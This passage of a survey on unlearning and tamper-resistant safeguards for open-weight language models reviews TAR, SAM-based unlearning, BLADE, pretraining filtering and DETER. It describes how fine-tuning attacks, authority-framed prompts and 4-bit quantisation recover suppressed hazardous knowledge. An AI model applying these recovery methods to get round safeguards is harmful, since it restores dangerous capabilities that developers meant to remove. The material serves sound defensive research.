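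Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, cast doubt on flatness as a goal. They analyse a two-layer image classifier trained by gradient ascent to forget some images and by ordinary training to retain the rest. They prove that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which usually keeps a network from memorising noise, still does so on the retained images but fits the forgotten ones much as ordinary gradient descent would. In their theory, SAM's main benefit is that it lets the developer put less weight on the retain loss and more on forgetting.

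Their own method, Sharp MinMax, does the opposite of what Fan and colleagues recommend. It splits the model in two, trains one part on the retained data with SAM, and trains the other to make the loss on the forgotten data as sharp as possible. It did best in their image experiments, especially on examples that the model had strongly memorised. Their evidence includes resistance to membership inference, an attack that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. A model can resist that attack and still relearn quickly, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other.

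### Simulating a whole fine-tuning run

One small step is a poor imitation of an attacker who fine-tunes for hundreds of steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, run the fine-tuning inside the training loop. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), borrows from meta-learning, which usually looks for starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks. TAR looks for starting weights that adapt badly to a particular one:

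$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low if the attack has failed. The procedure is:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, which need not be robust.
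2. Choose an attack from a prepared set and fine-tune the current model with it.
3. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ at the attacked weights.
4. Average this gradient over several attacks and apply it to the weights as they were before the attack, together with the gradient of the retain loss.
5. Repeat from step 2.

An exact gradient would have to account for how a change to the starting weights alters every step of the attack. TAR avoids this calculation by treating the attack's total change to the weights as fixed. SAM makes the same simplification for its single step.

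The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's own prediction loss, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but stayed low at later steps, so the training only briefly delayed the attacker. The researchers had more success with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Training for high entropy at the attacked weights eventually defeated the simulated attacker at every step.

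"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on the three WMDP subjects against up to 26 attacks. The attacks varied in learning rate, optimiser and data, and many were not used in training. TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and was far more resistant than 12 earlier safeguards at similar levels of general ability.

The tests were unusually broad for 2024, but not all the attacks were independent of the method. Tamirisa and colleagues added some after those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR, and could then adjust TAR to withstand them. They also acknowledge that TAR is less resistant to unfamiliar learning rates and to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA. Their threat model excludes attackers willing to use a large fraction of the computation that pretraining took.

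### Attacks on activations

Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, simulates an attacker that alters the model's activations rather than its weights. The attacker makes small changes that bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well despite them.

Perturbing activations partly imitates fine-tuning. If an attacker changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, the layer's output for input $a$ changes by $\Delta W a$, so a small change to the weights has the same effect as some small change to the activations. The simulated attacker has more freedom in that it can choose a different change for every token, while fine-tuning must use one set of weights for all of them. But fine-tuning can continue until it has moved the activations much further than the simulated attacker can.

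Representation noising, which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, trains the model so that its hidden states on harmful text look random, which should leave an attacker less information to recover. It does not simulate an attacker during training, and it is more like RMU than TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues found that it did not withstand their attacks.

### Later evaluations

These methods have done less well in later tests. Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and representation noising in 2024 and found that small changes to an evaluation, even a different random seed, could make a safeguard that had looked durable fail. Che and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds TAR fragile, along with SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning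 damage the model. Lee and colleagues found that UNDO, which damages the weights before distillation, resisted relearning better than the methods of this family they compared it with.

Relearning time differs widely between random seeds, which suggests that the weights contain an obstacle that some runs happen to avoid. If the knowledge were gone, an attacker would have to teach it from scratch with any seed, and the time needed should not vary much.

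Xiao and colleagues provide the most useful later evidence on SAM. They added it to six unlearning methods and ran the held-out recovery test on Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry gives accuracy after relearning, first without SAM and then with it.

| Method | WMDP-Bio (originally 64.0%) | WMDP-Cyber (originally 57.6%) | Years (originally 68.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 69.0% / 62.4% | 57.0% / 57.7% | 64.0% / 63.7% |
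| NPO | 66.7% / 61.9% | 57.1% / 57.7% | 63.4% / 62.9% |
| RMU | 49.8% / 49.0% | 54.6% / 53.5% | 64.3% / 65.6% |
| MLP breaking | 58.8% / 48.5% | 55.8% / 47.4% | 51.5% / 47.4% |
| RMU with CIR | 47.6% / 33.0% | 50.5% / 49.2% | 37.4% / 36.6% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 29.7% / 31.4% | 37.2% / 28.5% | 39.4% / 36.9% |

SAM lowered accuracy after relearning in 14 of the 18 comparisons, but only eight of those drops were larger than two points, or about one WMDP question. The largest improvement, for RMU with CIR on biology, came with a drop in MMLU from 63.7% to 57.2%, so some of it may be due to general damage to the model. One of the figures for MLP breaking with SAM is probably a mistake. The paper gives identical values for cybersecurity and Years on all five measures, including MMLU and the loss on Wikipedia text, and two separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce them.

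The NPO row is the closest to Fan and colleagues' experiment. With SAM, biology accuracy rose back to 61.9%, about two points below the original model's, and cybersecurity accuracy recovered completely. Xiao and colleagues used a different model and a much longer attack, with up to 100 epochs of fine-tuning instead of three. Their test was held out, so the fine-tuning had not retaught the facts that came back. At least for NPO, the protection that Fan and colleagues measured probably only delayed recovery.

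SAM helped more with methods that already resisted relearning, though not consistently. When added to MLP breaking with CIR, it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on cybersecurity but raised it by 1.7 points on biology. The larger gains may occur because CIR has already moved the update away from shared directions, leaving less for an attacker to restore quickly, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

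### Two loops without an attacker

TAR has an outer loop that trains the model and an inner loop that attacks it. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) also uses two loops, but its inner loop repairs the model. It takes three steps of ordinary training on the retain set before each forgetting step, so that damage to other knowledge doesn't accumulate.

The forget loss in the outer loop has a built-in stopping point:

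$$\mathcal{L}_f=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p_t)\big)$$

$H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at token $t$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\tau$ is 0.7. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss at a given token reaches zero when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 1,400 of them. A penalty that protects retained knowledge grows quickly when the retain loss exceeds a set limit, and shrinks slowly afterwards.

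BLADE does very well on benchmarks of forgetting. On TOFU, its combined score for forgetting and general usefulness was about 0.80 to 0.81 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On a benchmark of news articles, it remained stable through four rounds of unlearning, while the strongest competing method, PDU, collapsed after two.

But the model retrained without the forgotten authors scored only 0.66 to 0.68 on TOFU. BLADE scored higher partly because it gave the forgotten answers less probability than the retrained model, which had never seen them. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the retrained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 16.6% and BLADE gave them 0.2%. BLADE sometimes answered such questions with strings of meaningless tokens. A model that had never learned the answers would make an ordinary guess, so BLADE's high score is partly a sign of suppression.

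After one epoch of fine-tuning on the forget set, BLADE's combined score fell by an average of 69%, compared with 61% for PDU. Because this test retaught the forgotten facts, the drop does not show how much knowledge was still in the weights. BLADE's design is more informative on that point, because it trains only a small adapter and leaves the original weights frozen. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as an advantage that switching the adapter off restores the original model.

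The BLADE paper says that its training stops at weights that are only just sufficient for forgetting, with no safety margin against an attacker. It suggests adding an adversarial objective to the outer loop, which would make BLADE more like TAR.

### Slow relearning without removal

A model might relearn slowly because it has lost the knowledge, or because the usual optimisers move slowly from its current weights. Adding a second gate to the toy network shows how the second case could arise. Let

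$$z=g_1g_2K,$$

with $g_1=g_2=1$ and $K=6$ before unlearning. One way to unlearn the fact is to lower both gates to 0.01 and leave the store $K$ untouched. An oracle has open gates and an empty store. The table compares how the two relearn with steps of size 0.1.

| | Fact hidden: $g_1=g_2=0.01$, $K=6$ | Oracle: $g_1=g_2=1$, $K=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient at the start | 0.08 | 1.00 |
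| Output after 5 steps | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Output after 10 steps | 7.4 | 3.5 |

Each gate's effect on the output depends on the other gate, so when both are nearly closed, the gradient is almost zero and relearning is very slow. Once the gates begin to open, each makes the other open faster. In a test that stopped after five steps, the hidden fact would seem more thoroughly removed than a fact the model had never learned. If relearning began with both gates at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the output would reach 6.7 after five steps.

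SAM's penalty encouraged removal with one gate, but it can encourage hiding with two. If an attacker can move the weights by 0.1, the output rises to 0.04 where the fact is hidden and to 0.10 in the oracle, so the hidden version has the lower loss. If the attacker can move them by 0.5, the outputs rise to 0.79 and 0.60, so the oracle has the lower loss. Simulating a stronger attacker would therefore help, but Fan and colleagues found that a larger $\rho$ interfered with unlearning.

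Real networks also have many layers in sequence, so stalls of this kind are possible in them. Nobody seems to have shown that SAM or TAR produces them. But when Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR to maximise the attacker's prediction loss, the attack looked much the same, stalling for a few steps and then succeeding.

Even without a stall, relearning is slow in directions where the loss curves only gently, and Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why CIR's changes last. In those directions, raising the learning rate tenfold has about the same effect as taking ten times as many steps, so the same unlearned model could look robust or fragile depending on the learning rate and number of steps used in the test.

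The most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate in ordinary gradient descent, because training becomes unstable there if the steps are too large. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step size of 1/100 corrects the first direction in one step but removes only 1% of the remaining error in the second per step, so removing 99% of it takes about 458 steps. An optimiser that adjusted its step size to the curvature of each direction could correct both in one step.

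Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make this kind of slowness the goal. They measure delay by adding up, over the relearning steps, how far the model's error is above its final value. For gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, they prove that

$$\text{delay}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_u)-\mathcal{L}^*\big),$$

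where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures at the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss on the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is its lowest possible value. The bound rises if the model starts with worse predictions or if the curvatures become more unequal. Neither requires the knowledge to be gone. It is also only an upper limit, so raising it does not guarantee a longer delay.

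At every step, their unlearning method raises the loss on the data to be forgotten, shrinks the weights slightly and adds noise to them. This resembles a gradual version of the damage UNDO does to the weights. They tested the method on image classifiers, using plain gradient descent for relearning. It delayed relearning for a long time and kept accuracy close to that of a retrained model.

They then added the method's two parts, gradient ascent and noise, to existing ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Plain gradient descent cannot train this model, so they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, for the relearning. The delay fell from 538 to 517 with one existing method and from 530 to 507 with another, even though both models now produced fewer nude images. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam. The classifiers and the generator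 differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser, but it fits the worry that a delay measured with one optimiser may not hold for another.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Since rescaling the weights can by itself change how fast a model relearns, as Rosati and colleagues found, a single relearning curve cannot settle the matter. Several changes to the test would help:

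| Change to the test | If the knowledge is gone | If the knowledge is hidden and relearning is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Different learning rates, optimisers and weight scalings, with the best result kept for each model | The model does no better than an oracle | Some setting brings the knowledge back much faster than an oracle could learn it |
| Many more steps | The model's progress stays close to the oracle's | The model may start slowly and then overtake the oracle |
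| Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others | The other facts stay at the oracle's level | The other facts may come back |
| Teaching invented facts from the same field | The model learns old and new facts at about the same speed | Old facts come back faster than the model learns new ones, at least once relearning gets going |

The last comparison also helps to identify a model that has become bad at learning anything in the field. Such a model would learn invented facts more slowly than an oracle. Removing knowledge cannot by itself explain this difference, because the oracle lacks the forgotten knowledge.

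One successful attack shows that knowledge was hidden. A tester who finds no recovery may just have missed the right settings, so confidence in removal should depend on how varied and how long the attacks were. None of the papers that introduced SAM-based unlearning, TAR or BLADE reports comparing the unlearned model with an oracle on knowledge from pretraining.

If every practical attack were slow, a developer who only wants to prevent misuse might not care which explanation is right, because a model that still contained the knowledge would be as safe as one that had lost it. But the developer of an open-weight model has to choose the simulated attacks before release, while an attacker can study the released weights and try other optimisers until one works.

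## How model size changes the outcome

The relearning tests described so far used models of at most about 16 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are far bigger. Knowledge could plausibly be either easier or harder to remove from larger models, so these results may not apply to them.

### Two opposite predictions

A larger network has more room to store a fact in several places. As in the toy network, the extra copies would let a smaller step block the fact, leaving each copy more intact. A larger network also has more spare units that could learn to recognise the forgotten topic and block it without disturbing anything else. If this argument is right, unlearning should have fewer visible side effects in a larger model but remove less of the knowledge.

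The opposite argument is that a larger network can keep topics further apart. In a linear model, fine-tuning on a retained input undoes less of the forgetting if that input is less similar to the forgotten one. If the two inputs point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the fraction undone averages $1/d$, so widening a layer from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions would cut that fraction from about 0.1% to 0.02%. However, the directions for related facts, such as the capitals of France and Spain, are far from random. Extra width will help only if training uses it to separate them.

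Under both arguments, larger models should lose less general ability during unlearning, so observing this does not favor either one. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports that, among models that take images as well as text, a 13B model kept more of its general ability than a 7B one. The paper suggests that redundant parameters limit the damage, but redundancy could also protect the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

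### Knowledge that survives in another format

The clearest evidence that more knowledge stays hidden in larger models after unlearning comes from experiments on very small models. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four models of 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. For half the people, the training data also included questions and answers about details such as their employer or birth city. The models learned to answer such questions about the other half too, scoring around 80%.

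Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn the answers about some of these other people, using only questions and answers. They tested what was left by asking questions and by giving the models the start of a biography to complete. With gradient ascent, larger models suppressed the answers better but could still complete more of the biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened with model size. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, showed a similar trend. Training the models to say "I don't know" hardly affected their ability to complete the biographies at any size.

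This is direct evidence of suppression, since the models produced the facts in another format without any relearning. The trend with size is less certain, because Krishnan and colleagues unlearned the larger models more gently, which could by itself leave more of the biographies intact. They used a learning rate of 0.00008 for the two larger models, compared with 0.0002 for the two smaller ones, and gave the retain loss more weight in the larger models.

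The four models also learned from the same biographies, so the largest had about ten times as many parameters per person described as the smallest. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which may leave less spare capacity for each fact.

### How often a fact appeared in pretraining

The same experiment tested whether repetition makes a fact harder to unlearn. One group of people appeared in ten times as many biographies as another. In the 20-million-parameter model, unlearning reduced question-answering accuracy to below 20% for both groups, but the model's accuracy at completing biographies was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent group than for the other. Facts about the frequent group were harder to unlearn at all four model sizes. However, the extra biographies used new wordings, so the effect may come from varied wording as well as repetition.

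Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. The median count was about 4,900 for the rare capitals and 1.7 million for the common ones. When unlearning reduced general ability by the same amount, accuracy on reworded questions fell less for common facts than for rare ones. Where it did fall, the model could still judge the correct answers to be true almost perfectly. Common facts differ from rare ones in other ways (Beijing appears in many more related facts than Majuro), but the biographies, which have no such differences, showed a similar effect.

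A difference in unlearning between two commercial models of different sizes could come from their training data. If a developer trains a larger model on more text, a given fact will probably appear more often, which should make it harder to unlearn. But the rest of the text grows too, and this may weaken the model's memory of the fact. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted chosen texts into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and found that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. A model therefore remembers a password that appears once in a small corpus better than one that appears once in a large corpus.

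### Recovery through prompts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, report that trends across model sizes change direction depending on the subject being unlearned. They used two methods to unlearn facts about Harry Potter and US senators from OPT-2.7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. The first was gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model on retained text. The second, WHP, trains the model to continue forget-set prompts with generic text.

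To recover the facts, they reworded the questions so that the user appeared to have some authority, such as a job keeping records at Hogwarts. Their measure was

$$\text{relative recovery}=\frac{\text{recall with the authority prompt}-\text{recall with the direct question}}{\text{recall with the direct question}}.$$

For Harry Potter, relative recovery fell as the models grew, and its correlation with log model size was −0.92 for WHP and −0.96 for gradient ascent. For senators, it rose with model size under WHP (+0.87) and showed almost no trend under gradient ascent (−0.12). Each correlation is based on four models, so only the −0.96 is statistically significant.

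Even that correlation depends on how you count. The table gives recall after gradient ascent, first with the direct question and then with the authority prompt.

| Model | Harry Potter | Gain in points | Relative recovery | Senators | Gain in points | Relative recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 4.3% → 20.7% | 16.3 | 3.8 | 4.7% → 9.7% | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.0% → 25.3% | 16.3 | 1.8 | 6.0% → 19.3% | 13.3 | 2.2 |
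| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 33.0% | 17.0 | 1.1 | 20.0% → 34.0% | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.0% → 31.7% | 15.7 | 1.0 | 19.7% → 36.3% | 16.7 | 0.8 |

On Harry Potter, the authority prompt added about 16 points at every model size. Relative recovery falls as models get larger only because the smaller models answered fewer direct questions correctly, which makes their denominator smaller. For senators, the gain in points rises with size. Its correlation with log model size is +0.99, while the correlation for relative recovery is −0.12.

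The +0.87 for WHP on senators has a different problem. WHP lowered recall on direct questions by 30 points in the smallest model but by only 5 in the largest, so the largest had little to recover. The authority prompt still raised the largest model's recall from 30.3% to 48.7%. Some of that gain may be unrelated to unlearning, because authority prompts tend to name more people and places, and the original models also recalled more when prompts named more of them.

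The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The smallest model comes from a different family, and Shah and colleagues first fine-tuned most of the models on the subject, so newly reinforced knowledge is mixed with knowledge from pretraining. They then changed only the prompts, not the weights.

### Forgetting scores that stay flat

Within a single model family, size seems to make little difference to forgetting scores. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the invented authors in TOFU, then had the models unlearn a tenth of those authors. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct answers and fitted a power law, $s(N)=CN^{\alpha}$, to the scores $s$ and parameter counts $N$.

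Before unlearning, larger models recalled more. Scores rose with model size roughly as a power law, with an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for reworded ones. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters roughly doubled the first score and raised the second by about a third. After unlearning, the exponents were between −0.04 and 0.02, so the scores hardly depended on size, although they fluctuated too much to fit a power law well. The general usefulness score rose by about half from the smallest model to the largest.

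Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that larger models keep more useful ability without remembering more of what they were meant to forget. With their own method, MASC, memory scores stayed flat across model sizes partly because of its stopping rule. MASC stops training when the answers to be forgotten no longer clearly outrank the model's alternatives at enough positions, and this threshold was presumably the same for every size. SimNPO has no such rule but also gave flat scores, so the stopping rule cannot be the whole explanation.

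Models with the same score can also differ in how much knowledge remains. After SimNPO, the fitted overlap on the original questions was about 0.38 at every size. Before any training on TOFU, the smallest model scored 0.20 and the largest 0.43. Comparison with those scores would suggest that the smallest model retained some knowledge after unlearning and the largest retained none. But this can overstate what the smallest model retained, because fine-tuning also teaches the style of the answers, which raises the overlap even when the facts are wrong. A Llama 2 7B model trained only on the other authors scored 0.40. Without a retrained model at each size, it is unclear whether 0.38 reflects the same amount of remaining knowledge in all four models.

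The scores also don't show how much knowledge is left in the weights. On a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, Di Gennaro and colleagues used SimNPO to reduce the verbatim recall score to 0. Rounding the weights to 4 bits then raised it to 71.3. They tested only one model size, but the result shows that a model can score zero even when almost all of the knowledge is suppressed rather than removed.

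### Why the results conflict

| Study | Sizes | Source of the knowledge | Test of what remained | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | 20M to 210M | Training from scratch | Completing biographies | More remained |
| Shah and colleagues | 2.7B to 13B | Pretraining, usually reinforced by fine-tuning | Authority prompts | Depends on subject, method and measure |
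| Di Gennaro and colleagues | 0.5B to 7B | Fine-tuning | Original and reworded questions | Little change |

The first and last rows conflict less than they seem. In both experiments, larger models suppressed answers to questions about as well as smaller ones, or better. Krishnan and colleagues found the extra knowledge only because they also tested a format they had not used for unlearning. Reworded questions are much closer to the originals than the start of a biography is, so suppression is more likely to carry over to them.

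The source of the knowledge may matter too. Models forget facts from pretraining more slowly than facts from fine-tuning, and Chew and colleagues also found this gap when averaging over eight unlearning methods. A size effect could therefore be absent for TOFU authors, which models learn about in fine-tuning, and still exist for virology, which they learn in pretraining. Shah and colleagues did not match the Harry Potter and senator facts on how often they appeared in pretraining, so frequency could produce different trends for the two subjects. WHP and gradient ascent also gave different trends on the same senators, so a trend found with one unlearning method may not hold for another.

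None of these studies measured relearning across sizes, and the tests that did measure relearning mostly used models of similar size. Sondej and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has about 16 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token. In all three, one epoch of fine-tuning almost fully reversed the effect of older methods on harmful tendencies. Xiao and colleagues tested models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. These results suggest that the findings hold across model families, but they provide little evidence about the effect of size.

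The widest of the three size studies covers a 14-fold range of model sizes, but a trillion-parameter model would be over 60 times as large as DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Any claim about how unlearning works in the largest models is therefore conjecture, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about their own trends.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would use one model family, one subject learned in pretraining and one relearning budget:

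1. Pretrain models of at least four sizes on the same text, including a subject such as virology.
2. Pretrain an oracle model of each size on the same text without that subject.
3. Unlearn the subject from the first group, adjusting the strength so that every model loses the same share of its other abilities.
4. Fine-tune all the models on the same virology text, up to the same number of tokens. Try several learning rates and optimisers, and keep the best result for each model.

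The result for each size $N$ would be a ratio:

$$R(N)=\frac{\text{tokens the unlearned model needs to reach a set accuracy}}{\text{tokens the oracle needs to reach the same accuracy}}$$

A ratio near 1 would indicate removal, and a ratio near 0 would indicate suppression. The oracles are necessary because larger models may learn faster. Suppose a small unlearned model needs 10 million tokens and its oracle needs 20 million, while a large one needs 4 million and its oracle needs 8 million. The large model relearns with less than half as many tokens as the small one, but the ratio is 0.5 for both, so size did not change how much unlearning removed.

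If $R$ fell with size, unlearning would be leaving more hidden knowledge in larger models, as the redundancy argument predicts. If $R$ rose, the more likely reason would be better separation between topics. If $R$ stayed flat, it would be more reasonable to rely on small models, at least for the method tested. Comparisons of RMU with filtered models at several sizes come closest to this design, but they cover only one unlearning method.

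The Hubble models would allow a version of this test that takes less compute. At both 1 and 8 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with insertions, including biographies, that made up less than 0.1% of the total. The model trained without the insertions can serve as the oracle. Wei and colleagues also randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256, so a tester could compare model sizes on texts that appeared equally often. The tester could use the texts that appeared 0 times to measure how fast the same model learns something new. Wei and colleagues also released models trained on paraphrases of the inserted texts, which could help separate the effects of repetition and varied wording.

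Testing two model sizes can show whether their results differ, but it takes more sizes to establish a trend. Separate biographies may also be easier to remove than a subject like virology, where each fact is connected to many others, so a good result on Hubble would still need to be checked on such a subject.

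## Filtering and suppression during pretraining

A developer who filters a subject out of the pretraining data never has to remove it from the model. The filtered model is also close to an oracle, meaning a model trained without any data on the subject, so how well it resists fine-tuning shows roughly how well a model would resist it after complete removal.

### Filtering out biothreat text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

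1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from WMDP's collection of biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
2. A classifier, a smaller network trained on labelled documents. It reads the documents with two or more terms and removes those that score above a threshold.

Training began with 500 billion tokens of web text and ended with 50 billion tokens that included more science and more worked questions. The strong filter used only the blocklist, which removed 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter added the classifier in the second phase, which lowered the share of documents removed in that phase to 5.0%.

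O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP biology questions in two formats. For the multiple-choice test, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second format, the model saw each option separately, and they counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. Guessing gives 25% in both.

| Model | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | MMLU |
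|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models were close to chance in the second format. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps because the options still contained hints.

The main attack fine-tuned each model on WMDP's biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored well below the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement over circuit breaking, their post-hoc baseline, at more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Wikipedia articles on other subjects cannot teach a model virology, so they can only revive knowledge that is still in the weights.

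All four runs of the main attack used the same learning rate, one-fifteenth of the peak pretraining rate. Since resistance can depend heavily on the learning rate, a faster attack may exist. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can continue for thousands at little extra cost. They suspect that good training text would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and are only a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge.

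### Untested methods and text supplied in the prompt

The tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found is over only one family of post-hoc methods, circuit breaking, which they tested with and without latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation, is delicate to run and had done poorly in earlier tests. Their baselines also don't include RMU, NPO or UNDO, or newer methods such as CIR and RepSelect.

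Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the same test. This is unsurprising, because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the prompt supplies the information that the filter removed.

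O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument was stronger when models mostly answered single questions. A model that can carry out a long task with the document in its prompt could be much more useful than the document alone.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered model false biology. They used a language model to rewrite WMDP's papers with incorrect details, then mixed the results into the second phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it often raised the scores they wanted to lower. The result is only weak evidence against Roger's suggestion that training on false facts could remove true ones, because the filtered model had few true ones to replace.

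### Gradient ascent during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the text removed by filtering to train the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in that even small models can learn. They removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the tokens, from a corpus of educational web pages and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, at three to five times the current learning rate. This added about 2% to the computation.

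They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted held-out PubMed text as well as a model pretrained without filtering. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
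| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, gradient ascent during pretraining multiplied the budget an attacker needed by 20. The side effects were mostly in biology, the nearest subject the model was supposed to keep. Loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than in the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 after filtering alone, while loss on general text hardly changed.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to filtered models, which at every size then needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as models that were only filtered. This doesn't measure how well RMU removes knowledge, because the filtered models had little medical knowledge to lose. It shows only that RMU adds little resistance to relearning when a model already lacks the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, compares RMU and filtering as alternatives.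 In its experiments, a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to relearn medicine after document filtering as after RMU.

### Why timing seems to matter

The best evidence that gradient ascent works better during pretraining than after it comes from the 521-million-parameter model. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent after pretraining, with the same loss and the same medical documents, plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. The resulting model needed only 1.06 times as many tokens as filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for gradient ascent during pretraining. The loss on general text rose by about the same amount in both cases, 0.05 and 0.04.

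Part of the reason may be that ordinary training repairs side effects between the forgetting steps. In the model with three weights, retraining on fact B undid 98% of the forgetting of fact A. One round of forgetting and repair therefore lowers A by only 0.02, but it restores B, so about 50 rounds lower A by 1 without changing B.

The largest model in *DETER* went through about 1,250 such rounds. The repair steps required no extra compute because they were already part of pretraining. To do the same after pretraining, a developer would have to run 50 additional ordinary steps for every forgetting step. Consistent with this, gradient ascent during pretraining raised the 521-million-parameter model's loss on PubMed text by 11.10 relative to the unfiltered model, measured before the attack. Gradient ascent after pretraining raised it by only 0.47 for the same harm to performance on general text.

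This explanation implies that resistance depends on the amount of ordinary training around the forgetting steps, and that suppression need not begin early. Glarou and Jaggi's results from different starting points are consistent with this. With about the same number of forgetting steps, starting 60% of the way through pretraining gave more resistance than starting at the beginning, at all three model sizes they compared. The early start did less damage to biology in the 521-million-parameter model but was not what made the method work. If the explanation is right, a developer willing to pay for enough ordinary training might get similar results after pretraining.

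Repairing side effects explains how the suppression could be so strong, but not why it lasted when the attacker trained on medical text. A high starting loss is not enough to explain this, as a test at 113 million parameters showed. When the two kinds of step shared the optimizer's running record of past gradients, the PubMed loss rose by 10.99. When each kind had its own record, the loss rose by 0.47. Yet the attacker needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for either model as for one trained with filtering alone.

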